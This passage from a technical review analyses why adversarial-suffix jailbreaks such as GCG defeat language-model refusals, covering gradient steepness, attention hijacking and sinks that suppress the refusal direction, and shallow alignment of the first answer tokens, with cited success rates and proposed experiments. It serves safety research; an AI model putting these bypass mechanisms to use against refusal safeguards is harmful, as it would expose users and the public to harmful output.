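But the two gradients lie along the same line. An attacker who wants to lower the NLL of complying steps along (1 − s)∇d, and one who wants to raise the NLL of refusing steps along s∇d. Both step in the direction of ∇d. Once they rescale their steps to the same length, as Gu and colleagues do, the steps are identical. In this model a harmful target has no advantage over a refusal target, despite a gradient a thousand times larger. (Gu and colleagues did find an advantage in real models, so real models must differ from this one in some way that matters, most obviously in having more than two possible answers.)

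The table shows how the numbers change as refusal training pushes d down. Gradient sizes are multiples of the length of ∇d.

| Log-odds of complying, d | NLL of complying | Its gradient | NLL of refusing | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| −7 | 7.00 | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| −14 | 14.00 | 1.000 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 |

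The NLL of complying can rise without limit, but the length of its gradient cannot exceed that of ∇d. Training that moves d from −1 to −7 multiplies the NLL by more than five and the gradient by only 1.4. Going from −7 to −14 doubles the NLL and leaves the gradient practically unchanged. So a high NLL implies a gradient close to its maximum, and raising the NLL further barely increases it.

Much the same holds with a full vocabulary. The derivative of a target token's NLL is p − 1 with respect to its own logit, where p is the target's probability, and equals each other token's probability with respect to that token's logit. When the target is very unlikely, the norm of this gradient is between about 1 and √2. "Sure" and "walrus" are both unlikely first words after a harmful request, so their gradients with respect to the logits are about equally large. If the gradient for "Sure" is unusually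 large earlier in the network, the cause must be how the network turns activations into logits.

Safety training could have a real effect on ∇d, the rate at which the log-odds respond to a movement of the activation. The calculation does not determine that rate, and there is a plausible way for training to change it. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) starts from the gradient of the loss on a refusal's first token with respect to the last layer's activations. Training steps tend to move activations against this gradient, and the paper conjectures that the accumulated movement contributes to the refusal direction. But this conjecture about the direction's origin does not show that models became more sensitive to movement along it.

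In the two-outcome model, a high NLL also puts compliance further away. To raise d from −7 to zero, where the model is as likely to comply as to refuse, an attacker has to move a distance of about 7 divided by the length of ∇d. If the log-odds rise by 2 for each unit of movement, that distance is 3.5 units, compared with half a unit from d = −1. Safety training would make a model easier to push into complying only if it increased the length of ∇d by a larger factor than it increased the magnitude of d.

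The size of a gradient matters when a search adds up the losses for several requests, as GCG can. Suppose the model still refuses one request, at d = −7, and already complies with another, at d = +2. With a harmful target, the gradients are multiplied by 0.999 and 0.12, so the search focuses on the request the model still refuses. If the search instead tries to make refusals less likely, the factors are 0.0009 and 0.88, and it focuses almost entirely on the request the model already complies with. This is a practical reason to prefer a harmful target. It doesn't apply to a single request, because GCG uses gradients to rank possible replacements, and multiplying every gradient by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

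### The loss landscape

The most direct evidence that Gu and colleagues offer for steepness is a picture of the loss around an activation h. They moved the activation along two directions at once, the gradient-based disturbance and a random one:

h′ = h + β δ(gradient) + γ δ(random)

They varied β and γ each from 0 to 1 in 50 steps and plotted the NLL as a surface. The surface bends much more sharply along the gradient direction, so they inferred that the model is far more sensitive to disturbances along the gradient.

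The gradient direction is expected to be steep, because the gradient of any smooth loss, in any model, is the direction in which that loss changes fastest per unit of movement. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is also nearly perpendicular to the gradient. With 3,000 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity between them is about 1/√3000, or 0.018, so the slope along the gradient is around 55 times the slope along a typical random direction. Keeping only the signs of the gradient's entries, as Gu and colleagues do, lowers this to perhaps 44 times, if the entries are roughly normally distributed. The NLL of a harmless completion, such as a cake recipe, would show a similar difference.

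The figure is even less useful here because Gu and colleagues drew it from 20 samples on Llama-3.2-3B-Base, a model from before safety training. A steep direction in that model can't be a product of safety training, and they plot no chat model for comparison. They also don't plot the gradient of a refusal, which would be needed to show that harmful text is steeper. The figure does show that the difference between the directions persists over long distances, since β = 1 means a movement as long as the activation itself. That persistence doesn't follow from the local argument about slopes.

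Gu and colleagues call the surface's shape "sharper curvature". Slope and curvature are different things, though, and the difference matters for an attack. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, has a convenient way to separate them. It defines a margin R as the log-probability of a refusal's opening minus the log-probability of a compliant opening, and approximates how R changes when the activation moves a distance α along some direction:

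R(α) ≈ R₀ + αg + ½α²c

Here g is the slope and c is the curvature. Suppose the margin starts at 7 and the slope is −2. With no curvature, the margin reaches zero at a distance of 3.5. With a curvature of 0.4, it falls to 2 at a distance of 5 and then rises again, so the model never comes to prefer complying along that path, despite the steep initial slope.

In the two-outcome model, the curvature of the harmful text's NLL with respect to d is s(1 − s). It peaks at 0.25 when the model is undecided and is only 0.0009 at d = −7, so the NLL of a harmful answer is nearly linear in d when the model firmly refuses. Strong curvature there would have to come from how the network computes d, and finding it would be much more interesting than finding a large gradient.

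### The refusal–affirmation logit gap

The claim that safety training makes compliant openings less likely has better support. Li and Liu (2025), who began the work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured this on three small models in *Logit-Gap Steering*. For each request, they looked at the point where the model chooses its first word and subtracted the highest logit among a list of affirmative tokens from the highest logit among a list of refusal tokens. A positive gap means the model leans towards refusing. The first version of the paper only argued that safety training should widen this gap, but a later version compared base and chat models on all 520 AdvBench requests.

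The table shows the median gaps. The last two columns give the size of the harmful text's gradient as a share of its maximum. These shares are rough calculations from the medians, not measurements by Li and Liu. The calculations use the two-outcome model, as if the top refusal token and the top affirmative token were the only choices.

| Model | Median gap, base | Median gap, chat | Implied gradient, base | Implied gradient, chat |
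|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 | 2% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.8 | +12.7 | 69% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | +2.4 | +14.8 | 92% | 100% |

The gap was wider in the chat model on at least 97.5% of requests in every family. A difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities, so the change in that ratio is large. In the median case for Llama, the refusal token went from about twice as likely as the affirmative token to over 300,000 times as likely.

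Yet the implied gradient hardly changes for Llama and Gemma, because their base models were already slightly more likely to refuse than to comply. It grows much larger only for Qwen, whose base model was more likely to comply. The arithmetic therefore supports a limited version of Gu and colleagues' view. Safety training strengthens the gradient of a harmful opening in a model that would otherwise have complied, and most of the strengthening happens by the time the model is fairly unlikely to comply. Further training mainly increases the distance the activation must move to close the gap. For Llama, that distance would be about sixteen times as great if its sensitivity stayed the same.

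Li and Liu used the chat model's prompt format for both versions. Base models are trained on little or no text in that format, so the base figures may not reflect how those models treat harmful requests in ordinary text. All three models are also tiny by current standards.

The gap is also an imperfect guide to whether a model will refuse, and its accuracy varies widely between models. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026) tested it on four other chat models with 100 prompts each, using the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt the model refused has a larger gap than a randomly chosen one it answered, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.91 for Qwen3 4B, 0.80 for Mistral 7B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5 7B.

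### The Purple Problem

If a high NLL is enough to produce a strong gradient, the same kind of search should work on any output that training has made unlikely, harmful or not. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, ran an experiment that bears on this, although they designed it to evaluate defences. They defined an answer as unsafe if it contained the word "purple" and safe otherwise. This definition leaves no borderline cases, and the word itself is harmless.

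They generated 3,552 questions that would tend to elicit the word, then fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models to avoid it. Their main method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Before this training, the models avoided the word in 11% to 15% of their answers to test questions, and afterwards all three avoided it every time. When asked what colour red and blue make, one model replied that they make a colour intermediate between the two.

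The researchers then used GCG to search for suffixes that made each model begin its answer with "Purple". With the suffixes attached, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Too little training doesn't explain the failure, because a tenth of the data was enough for perfect behaviour on ordinary questions, and the researchers kept training the models well after their preference for purple-free answers had stopped increasing.

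A suffix search can make a model produce a harmless word it has learned to avoid, much as it can make a model produce harmful answers. This is evidence against any explanation that depends on something specific to harmful text, such as leftover knowledge of dangerous subjects or an internal representation of harm. It is consistent with a broader version of Gu and colleagues' view, that suppressing any output makes the direction toward it steep. Kim and colleagues measured success rates but did not compare gradients before and after training.

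They do report how hard the search was, and this fits the broader version badly. On one model, a suffix that made the untrained version say "purple" was short and quick to find. After fine-tuning, the search needed a suffix at least five times as long and more than five times as many steps. If training had made the suppressed word easier to reach by sharpening its gradient, one would expect the search to get easier, or at least not so much harder. The result is closer to what the two-outcome model suggests, where training leaves a usable gradient but adds distance. (A defender of the steepness view could reply that the untrained model was willing to say "purple" anyway, so the comparison isn't quite fair. That is a reasonable reply, and only a measurement of the gradients themselves would answer it.)

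Kim and colleagues also trained the models against the suffixes. They added suffixes to half of the training questions, and the models then resisted every new suffix from the same kind of search. But when they ran the search again on the newly trained models, it found suffixes that brought avoidance back down to between 0% and 8.7%. For the model based on Llama-2, this worked only after they left the usual chat template out of the search. The new suffixes were longer again and took still more steps to find, so training made the attack harder each time without completely preventing the models from producing the word.

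### What a direct test would measure

A test needs text that is neither harmful nor a refusal but is as unlikely as the harmful answer. Otherwise a large gradient could just reflect a high NLL. One could compute the gradient of the NLL at the same layer for a harmful opening, a refusal and an irrelevant sentence, all of the same length, with each token of the irrelevant sentence about as improbable as the corresponding token of the harmful opening. The refusal can't have the same NLL as the harmful opening in a model that refuses, so comparing those two would require dividing out the factors s and 1 − s, or measuring the slope of the margin R instead.

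The same measurements should be made on a base model and the chat model built on it, using the same prompt format. Safety training can also change the length of activations, so it makes sense to express the slopes relative to that length. If Gu and colleagues are right, the harmful text will have a larger gradient than the equally unlikely irrelevant text, and most of this excess will appear only after safety training. If the excess is absent, or is just as large in the base model, the high NLL explains the strong gradient and safety training has added no special geometry.

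*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) examines why the gradients for harmful prompts on Llama-2-7B-Chat are concentrated in a few directions. One possible reason is that the answers paired with those prompts are all refusals, which resemble one another. To test this, the researchers paired 200 harmful prompts and 200 benign prompts with the same pool of 200 refusals. The shared refusals accounted for only part of the concentration, which suggests some interaction between harmful prompts and refusals. The steepness claim lacks a control of this kind. The result gives mild support to the view that safety training leaves a distinctive geometry, although concentration in a few directions is not the same as steepness.

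The closest existing work on curvature is *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026). It computes a matrix of second derivatives, which it calls a steering Hessian, to find the directions in activation space along which a model is most sensitive. The paper reports that the sharpest directions are the ones that most undermine safety behaviour, and that finding them requires no adversarial search. In one test on a Qwen model, a standard steering vector cut the refusal rate from 78% to 36%. When the researchers removed the vector's sharp components, the refusal rate rose to 98%. This is better evidence that refusal depends on unusually sensitive directions than the loss landscape provides. It does not establish that safety training made them sensitive, which would require the same calculation on a base model.

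Researchers have also studied sharpness with respect to a model's weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) estimates how quickly refusals deteriorate as weights change, to explain why harmless fine-tuning can damage them. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the loss landscape for harmful content keeps its structure through fine-tuning on an ordinary task. A suffix changes only the activations, and a model could be fragile to one kind of change and robust to the other, so neither result is evidence about suffixes.

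## The view that suffixes work by suppressing the refusal signal

Gu and colleagues' view covers how strongly a model reacts when something disturbs its activations, but not what a suffix does to those activations. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues suggested that a suffix stops the refusal signal from reaching the point where the model begins its answer.

In a chat prompt, the suffix sits between the harmful request and the template tokens just before the answer. Those template tokens receive information about the request through attention. On this view, the suffix draws their attention away from the request, so the request contributes less to their activations. The activations then no longer lie far along the refusal direction, and the model answers as if the request were harmless.

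There is good evidence that successful suffixes lower the refusal signal, and that they do so through attention. It is less clear that the lower signal makes the model comply. A model that is about to comply probably has a weak refusal signal whatever the reason, so a measured drop could cause compliance or accompany it without causing it. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to change the attention or the signal directly and see whether the model's answer changes.

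### How a suffix could weaken the signal

Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens. For token i, the output of a head is a weighted sum:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ uⱼ

Here uⱼ is the vector that the head copies from token j, and the attention weight aᵢⱼ is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. The softmax makes these weights sum to one, so more attention to the suffix leaves less for the other tokens.

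Suppose an attention head at the last template token gives a weight of 0.6 to the request and 0.4 to the template. Per unit of weight, the request contributes 10 units along the refusal direction and the template contributes nothing, so the head writes 6 units. Now a suffix takes half of the attention, which leaves 0.3 for the request and 0.2 for the template. If the suffix contributes nothing along the refusal direction, the head writes 3 units. If it contributes −4 per unit of weight, the head writes 3 − 2 = 1 unit. A suffix can therefore dilute the refusal signal, as any text that attracts attention would, or contribute in the opposite direction, which requires particular text.

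A token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The suffix comes after the request, so it cannot change the activations of the request's tokens, and whatever the model computed about the request in those activations is still there. The suffix can affect the first word of the answer only if the template tokens attend to it.

### One suffix on one small model

Arditi and colleagues tested this idea with one optimised suffix on one model, the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen, the smallest of their 13. They compared harmful requests alone, with the optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of equal length. The optimised suffix greatly reduced the activation's alignment with the refusal direction, while the random one did not. With the optimised suffix, the attention heads that normally write most strongly to that direction also attended less to the request and more to the suffix.

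The random suffix is a useful control because it shows that extra text alone doesn't weaken the refusal signal. But the researchers call this part of their work preliminary, and one suffix on one small model can't show that other suffixes work the same way. They also chose a suffix that was known to work and measured its effects without trying to reverse them. Their result is consistent with lost attention causing the jailbreak, but also with something else causing it and the refusal signal falling as a consequence.

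### Reduced perception of harmfulness

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) was much broader, covering 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts. Most of the jailbreaks were readable, such as requests for a poem or a role-play, and two used GCG suffixes. The main tests used four chat models that are fairly easy to jailbreak.

For each type of jailbreak that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector. They ran the model on the same request with and without the jailbreak, took the difference between the activations at the last token of the instruction, and averaged it over 282 requests. The vectors for different jailbreaks were similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model. In three of the four models, the vectors also pointed partly away from a harmfulness vector computed from harmful questions and harmless rewrites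 of them.

They then reran successful jailbreaks while subtracting jailbreak vectors from the model's activations. The table shows how many of the jailbreaks still worked, averaged over the vectors. For the last column, they first removed each vector's component along the harmfulness direction.

| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without the harmfulness part |
|---|---|---|---|
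| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |

The researchers computed a vector from GCG suffixes for three models, and on all three it stopped every jailbreak in the sample. It is surprising that a vector derived from gibberish also stops role-play jailbreaks, and this is some evidence that the two attacks shift the activations in a similar way.

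Subtracting the jailbreak vectors provides weaker evidence that both attacks succeed by moving activations away from harmfulness. Subtracting a vector that points away from harmfulness adds some harmfulness, and the researchers confirmed that adding enough makes a model refuse even harmless questions. The subtraction might therefore override a jailbreak without reversing what the jailbreak did. It also lowered Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by up to 16 percentage points. The opposite experiment is more convincing. When the researchers added jailbreak vectors to the activations for plain harmful requests, the models complied much more often than with a random vector. These requests contained no jailbreak text, so the movement itself must have caused the compliance.

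That movement appears to reflect a loss of perceived harm more on some models than on others. Removing the harmfulness part of the vectors eliminated most of their power to stop jailbreaks on the Vicuna models but almost none of it on MPT, so something other than perceived harm must explain their effect there. The size of the drop in perceived harmfulness also poorly predicts how well a jailbreak works. Requests for a poem produced one of the largest drops, but on Vicuna 13B they succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 86% for GCG.

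The researchers' measure of harmfulness may also partly reflect refusal. Their main vector comes from the end of the instruction, where the decision to refuse may already be visible. When they averaged over all the instruction's tokens to capture more of the harm itself, the drops were smaller in every model except MPT. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

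### Attention hijacking

Some suffixes found by GCG work on many requests that the search never used, while others work on few. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov et al., 2025) calls the first kind more universal and attributes the difference to attention.

Ben-Tov and colleagues first traced the attack's route through the model. They used attention knockout, which blocks one group of tokens from attending to another and leaves every other connection in place. They also used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another, for example from a successful attack into a failed one. These interventions showed that the attack depends on information flowing from the suffix to the last template tokens before the answer, a mechanism they describe as shallow and critical.

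Part of this result follows from the architecture. The suffix can influence the first word of the answer only through the template tokens, so blocking that route necessarily removes its influence on that word. But the model can attend to the suffix directly when generating later words, and the knockout is informative mainly because the attack still fails despite this direct access.

Next, they measured how far the suffix dominates what the template tokens receive. Attention weights alone are a poor measure, because a token with a high weight can still contribute little if the vector copied from it is short. But a head's output is a sum, so one can split it exactly into the part that came from the suffix and the part that came from everything else. A dominance score compares the suffix's part with the whole. A simple version, which may differ in detail from theirs, is

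dominance of suffix = (o_suffix · o) / (o · o)

where o is the total that attention writes to the token and o_suffix is the suffix's part of it. Suppose the request contributes (3, 0) and the suffix contributes (−1, 4). The total is (2, 4), and o · o is 20. The suffix's score is (−2 + 16)/20 = 0.7 and the request's is 6/20 = 0.3. The template token is now mostly a reflection of the suffix, even though the request's contribution is nearly as long as before the suffix arrived. (The scores always sum to one, but a single score can be above one or below zero when the contributions oppose each other.)

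Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes dominated the template tokens to an unusual degree, which they call hijacking. The more universal suffixes also hijacked more strongly. This makes sense if a dominant suffix leaves the request with little influence on those tokens, since the suffix's success should then depend less on which request it is attached to.

Dominance and universality are correlated, but the researchers also changed dominance in both directions. When they made the search favour suffixes that hijack strongly, universality rose, by as much as five times in some cases, without extra computation. When they weakened the hijacking while the model was running, attack success fell by at least half, with little loss of general ability. The second result is particularly useful because the prompt stays the same, so a change in wording can't explain the lower success rate.

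These experiments are good evidence that hijacking helps suffixes work, but they are weaker evidence about the role of the refusal signal. A dominance score counts everything the template tokens receive from the suffix, whatever its content. A suffix could therefore score highly by removing the refusal signal or by adding something close to an instruction to begin by agreeing. Weakening the hijacking would block either effect.

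### Attention sinks

Work on attention sinks connects more directly to the refusal direction. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, by Wong, Zhang and colleagues, describes a sink as a token that receives disproportionately high attention despite having little meaning. The usual example is the token that marks the beginning of the text, but other tokens can also become sinks.

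*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026) reports that the tokens of adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Amplifying the sinks' influence on the rest of the model raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut attack success by up to 84%. These are presumably relative changes, since a success rate cannot rise by 276 percentage points. A 276% increase would take a success rate from 10% to about 38%, and an 84% cut would take a rate from 50% to 8%. Typical effects may be much smaller than these maximums.

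The researchers traced the effect to the refusal direction. The sink tokens add small perturbations along it, which accumulate across layers and reduce the residual stream's alignment with refusal. This suggests that the suffix does more than dilute the refusal signal, and it corresponds to the suffix in the earlier arithmetic that contributes −4 instead of zero. They report the same pattern in several models and for several kinds of suffix attack, whereas Arditi and colleagues examined a single case.

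The researchers intervened on the influence of the sinks, so it is fair to conclude that sinks contribute to the success of the attacks. But they only observed the accompanying fall in refusal alignment, which is weaker evidence that sinks work by suppressing the refusal signal. Amplifying a sink amplifies everything the token writes, including anything that makes an agreeable opening more likely, so the attacks could be succeeding for another reason. To show that the effect depends on the refusal direction, one would have to amplify the sinks while holding the projection on that direction fixed, and find that attack success no longer rises.

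### Which suffixes transfer, and to which requests

If suffixes work by suppressing the refusal signal, then how far the signal falls should predict which suffixes work on which requests. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four models, they used GCG to generate 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried each of the 10,000 suffixes on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 transfer attempts per model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model judged the answers, and its verdicts agreed with human checks 98.65% of the time.

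Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix could even fail on the request it was optimised for but succeed on others. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one barely predicted transfer. It explained less than 5% of the variation, even in the model where it mattered most.

The researchers then measured three quantities at the end of the instruction. Refusal connectivity is how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction. The suffix push is how far the suffix lowers the activation's projection onto that direction. The orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation in all the directions perpendicular to refusal, taken together.

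In the earlier example, the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the harmful request is at (6, 7). Its projection onto that direction, 9.2, is its refusal connectivity. A suffix moves the activation to (5, 2), where the projection is 4.6. The push is the drop in projection, which is also 4.6. The total movement is (−1, −5), and subtracting its component along the refusal direction leaves the orthogonal shift, (1.76, −1.32), which has length 2.2.

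Ball, Hasrati and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on all three quantities to see which of them predicts success. The model accounted for some requests and some suffixes being more successful than others. Each number in the table is the change in the log-odds of success when that quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages. The last column shows how much of the variation the measured quantities explain.

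| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna 13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |

Suffix push is the most reliable predictor. It has the largest coefficient in three of the four models and the second largest, after refusal connectivity, in Vicuna. A coefficient of 3.05 multiplies the odds of success by about 21, which would raise a 1% chance to about 18%. The pattern is weaker in Llama 3.2, where the three quantities together explain only 19% of the variation in success.

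Refusal connectivity is harder to interpret. When the researchers used it as the only predictor, it had a significant effect in Vicuna but not in the other three models. It became important in Qwen and Llama-2 only when the regression also included the push. This may be because the final projection is defined as the connectivity minus the push, so when two requests receive the same push, the one that started further along the refusal direction ends further along it. A request that starts further along may also be pushed back further, which could hide the effect of connectivity when it is the only predictor. A simpler reading of the table is that success depends largely on where the activation ends up.

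By itself, orthogonal shift has a positive effect in every model. When the regression includes the other quantities, its effect is small and turns negative in Vicuna and Llama-2. Movement outside the refusal direction may still matter, because orthogonal shift measures only the length of the movement across thousands of dimensions, most of which have nothing to do with refusal. A short move in the right perpendicular direction could therefore help a suffix succeed more than a long move in an irrelevant one.

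The same measures predict transfer between models to some extent. Results for suffixes moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen resembled those within Qwen, but too few suffixes worked in the other direction for any predictor to be significant. Angell and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, went beyond correlation by making models more alike through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. They used only harmless data, and jailbreaks then transferred more often. The prompts they discuss are personas and ciphers, so their result bears only indirectly on suffixes.

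### Testing whether the push causes success

All the regression results are correlations, and we should expect a strong correlation even if the push causes nothing. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues measured the projection after the model had read the suffix, and by then the activation already reflects whether the model is going to refuse.

They did try two interventions. In the first, they had a model write ten versions of each request and checked whether versions less aligned with refusal were easier to jailbreak. Those versions were easier to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2, so alignment accounted for about 1% and 3% of the variation. Rewording a request also changes more than its alignment with refusal, so even this small effect may have another cause.

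The other intervention added a reward for a larger push to GCG's loss. On Llama 3.2, the share of request–suffix pairs that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six strengths, and at the two highest strengths it fell below where it had started. A reward for a larger orthogonal shift, tested on far fewer pairs, raised success from 1.5% to 2.7%. The researchers take both results as support for their statistics. It seems to me more accurate to call them weak support, 

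since the reward for an orthogonal shift helped at least as much as the reward for a push, although the regression had given the push far more weight.

A cleaner experiment would copy the suffix's effect on the refusal direction and nothing else. It would run the harmful request without the suffix, lower the projection onto that direction at the template tokens by as much as the suffix does, and count how often the model complies. If the model complies as often as it does with the suffix, the weaker refusal signal is enough to explain the attack. If it complies less often, the suffix must also be doing something else.

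Directional ablation is a rough, more drastic version of this experiment, because it removes the projection completely. If suffixes worked only by lowering that projection, they should never do better than ablation. But in the comparison by Arditi and colleagues, suffixes optimised separately for each request did better than ablation on all three Llama-2 models with their default system prompts, by more than 30 percentage points on the largest. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since ablation used the same direction for every request. Ablation also did much better without the system prompt. Still, given the size of the gap, the suffixes probably do more on these models than suppress the difference-in-means direction.

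### Suppressing an independent refusal direction

Suffixes may also suppress other refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether an input could do this. They took a refusal direction that was representationally independent of the difference-in-means direction, meaning that ablating either one did not change how strongly the other was present in the activations. They then searched for suffixes that would lower the activation along this direction, and these suffixes reached an attack success rate of 36%.

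This intervention is on the prompt, so it shows that text can break refusals by suppressing such directions, without a researcher editing the activations by hand. But the search was designed to suppress that direction, so the result doesn't establish that ordinary GCG suffixes, which are optimised only to elicit an agreeable opening, do the same. It also doesn't rule out an effect on the difference-in-means direction, because one suffix can lower both directions' activations even when the directions are independent under ablation.

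If ordinary suffixes use several refusal directions, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues' measurements would count movement along only one of them as push. Movement along the others would count as orthogonal shift, mixed with a lot of irrelevant movement, which could partly explain why that predictor is so inconsistent. Measuring the push along each known refusal direction separately would show whether the unexplained 81% of the variation in Llama 3.2 is also due to refusal or to something else.

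## The view that the first words of the answer decide the outcome

While the refusal-suppression view mostly concerns the moment just before the answer begins, a third view concerns what happens afterwards. It holds that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that has started to comply tends to carry on. On this view, a suffix search with a harmful target works because it gets the model to start complying, regardless of how steep the loss is in activation space.

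*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea and calls the problem shallow safety alignment. There is strong evidence that the first words of the answer matter a great deal, but weaker evidence that they fully explain why optimised suffixes succeed.

### How fixing the opening changes the odds

The probability of a full harmful answer is a product of two parts:

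P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening)

In a hypothetical case, a chat model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.001. Once it has begun, it has a 2% chance of switching to a refusal at each of the next 30 tokens, and after that it never switches. The chance that it gets through all 30 without switching is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55, so the probability of a full harmful answer is 0.001 × 0.55 = 0.00055. If something guarantees the harmful opening but leaves the chance of switching at each later token unchanged, the first factor becomes 1 and the probability rises to 0.55, a thousandfold increase.

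The model still switches to a refusal 45% of the time, even though the chance of switching is never more than 2% at any one token. It can switch because the harmful request is still in the text, and every new token of the answer can attend to it. If further training raised the chance of switching from 2% to 10% per token, only about 4% of the answers would finish without a refusal.

Qi and colleagues use a more extreme case to define the problem. Training could reduce the probability of the first harmful token to zero, yet leave the model certain to complete the harmful answer once that token appears. The model would look perfectly safe in ordinary tests, even though all of its safety would depend on one token.

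### The evidence for shallow alignment

Qi and colleagues first showed that a refusal's opening words can prevent most harmful answers even without safety training. They gave 330 harmful requests to two base models, started the answers with five different refusal openings, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. Without a supplied opening, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma 7B to 85.4%. When the answers began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The least effective openings still lowered them to 16.4% and 14.1%. Base models learn how refusals continue from the many examples in their training text, so refusal training could achieve most of its effect just by making those openings likely.

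To see whether training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared each chat model with its base model at every token of a set of harmful answers. They used the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution p differs from another, q:

KL = Σᵢ p(token i) log [p(token i) / q(token i)]

Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the base model gives them probabilities of 0.5 each and the chat model gives them 0.01 and 0.99, the divergence is about 0.64. If the base model gives them 0.9 and 0.1 and the chat model gives them 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence is only 0.002. In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

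The chat model can still switch to a refusal partway through an answer when the divergence is low. In the invented case above, suppose the base model would switch with probability 0.1% per token instead of 2%. The divergence at each token would be only about 0.04, but that difference is enough to stop nearly half of the harmful answers.

Real models behave somewhat like this. Qi and colleagues forced Llama-2-7B-Chat to begin with the first tokens of a harmful answer, then let it continue. They trained a second version on 256 recovery examples, in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. The table gives attack success rates for both versions.

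| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens forced | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens forced | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens forced | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens forced | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Five tokens produce most of the effect, and going from 20 to 40 adds almost nothing. More than 40% of attempts still fail, so saying that the first words decide the outcome is an exaggeration even for this model.

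Recovery training nearly eliminates the effect of a forced opening but only halves GCG's success on the same requests. If a suffix only produced a compliant opening, the training would probably work about equally well against both. Unlike a forced opening, a suffix stays in the prompt, where the later tokens of the answer can attend to it, so it might also weaken the model's tendency to switch to refusing partway through.

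Qi and colleagues also found evidence in fine-tuning, where an attacker changes the model's weights. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers, the loss and its gradient with respect to the weights were largest at the first few tokens, and six training steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. They then repeated the attack with a penalty that mainly kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values. After full training, the rate was 88.9% without the penalty and 4.6% with it. The penalty hadn't stopped the model from learning in general, since it could still learn harmless tasks such as summarising about as well as before. This is good causal evidence that much of the model's safety depends on the early tokens.

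Safety training raises the loss mostly at the start of a harmful answer, so a gradient computed on the whole answer will mostly reflect the opening words. This also matters for the steepness view.

Defenders can also use the influence of the first words. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes two methods that protect only the first two or first five tokens as a model writes. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before its reply. The trained and untrained versions differ most around the decision and hardly at all after it, which is consistent with an early commitment determining the rest.

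### Autoregressive consistency

Training on whole refusals affects mainly their first words, and Qi and colleagues think the training data are responsible. People don't write examples in which an answer starts to help with something harmful and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards for its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful start that the training could penalise.

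*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on gradients. Autoregressive consistency is the paper's term for a model's tendency to continue in the way the text has been going. Formally, it means that for any small ε there is a position in the answer after which the base model gives every next token a probability above 1 − ε.

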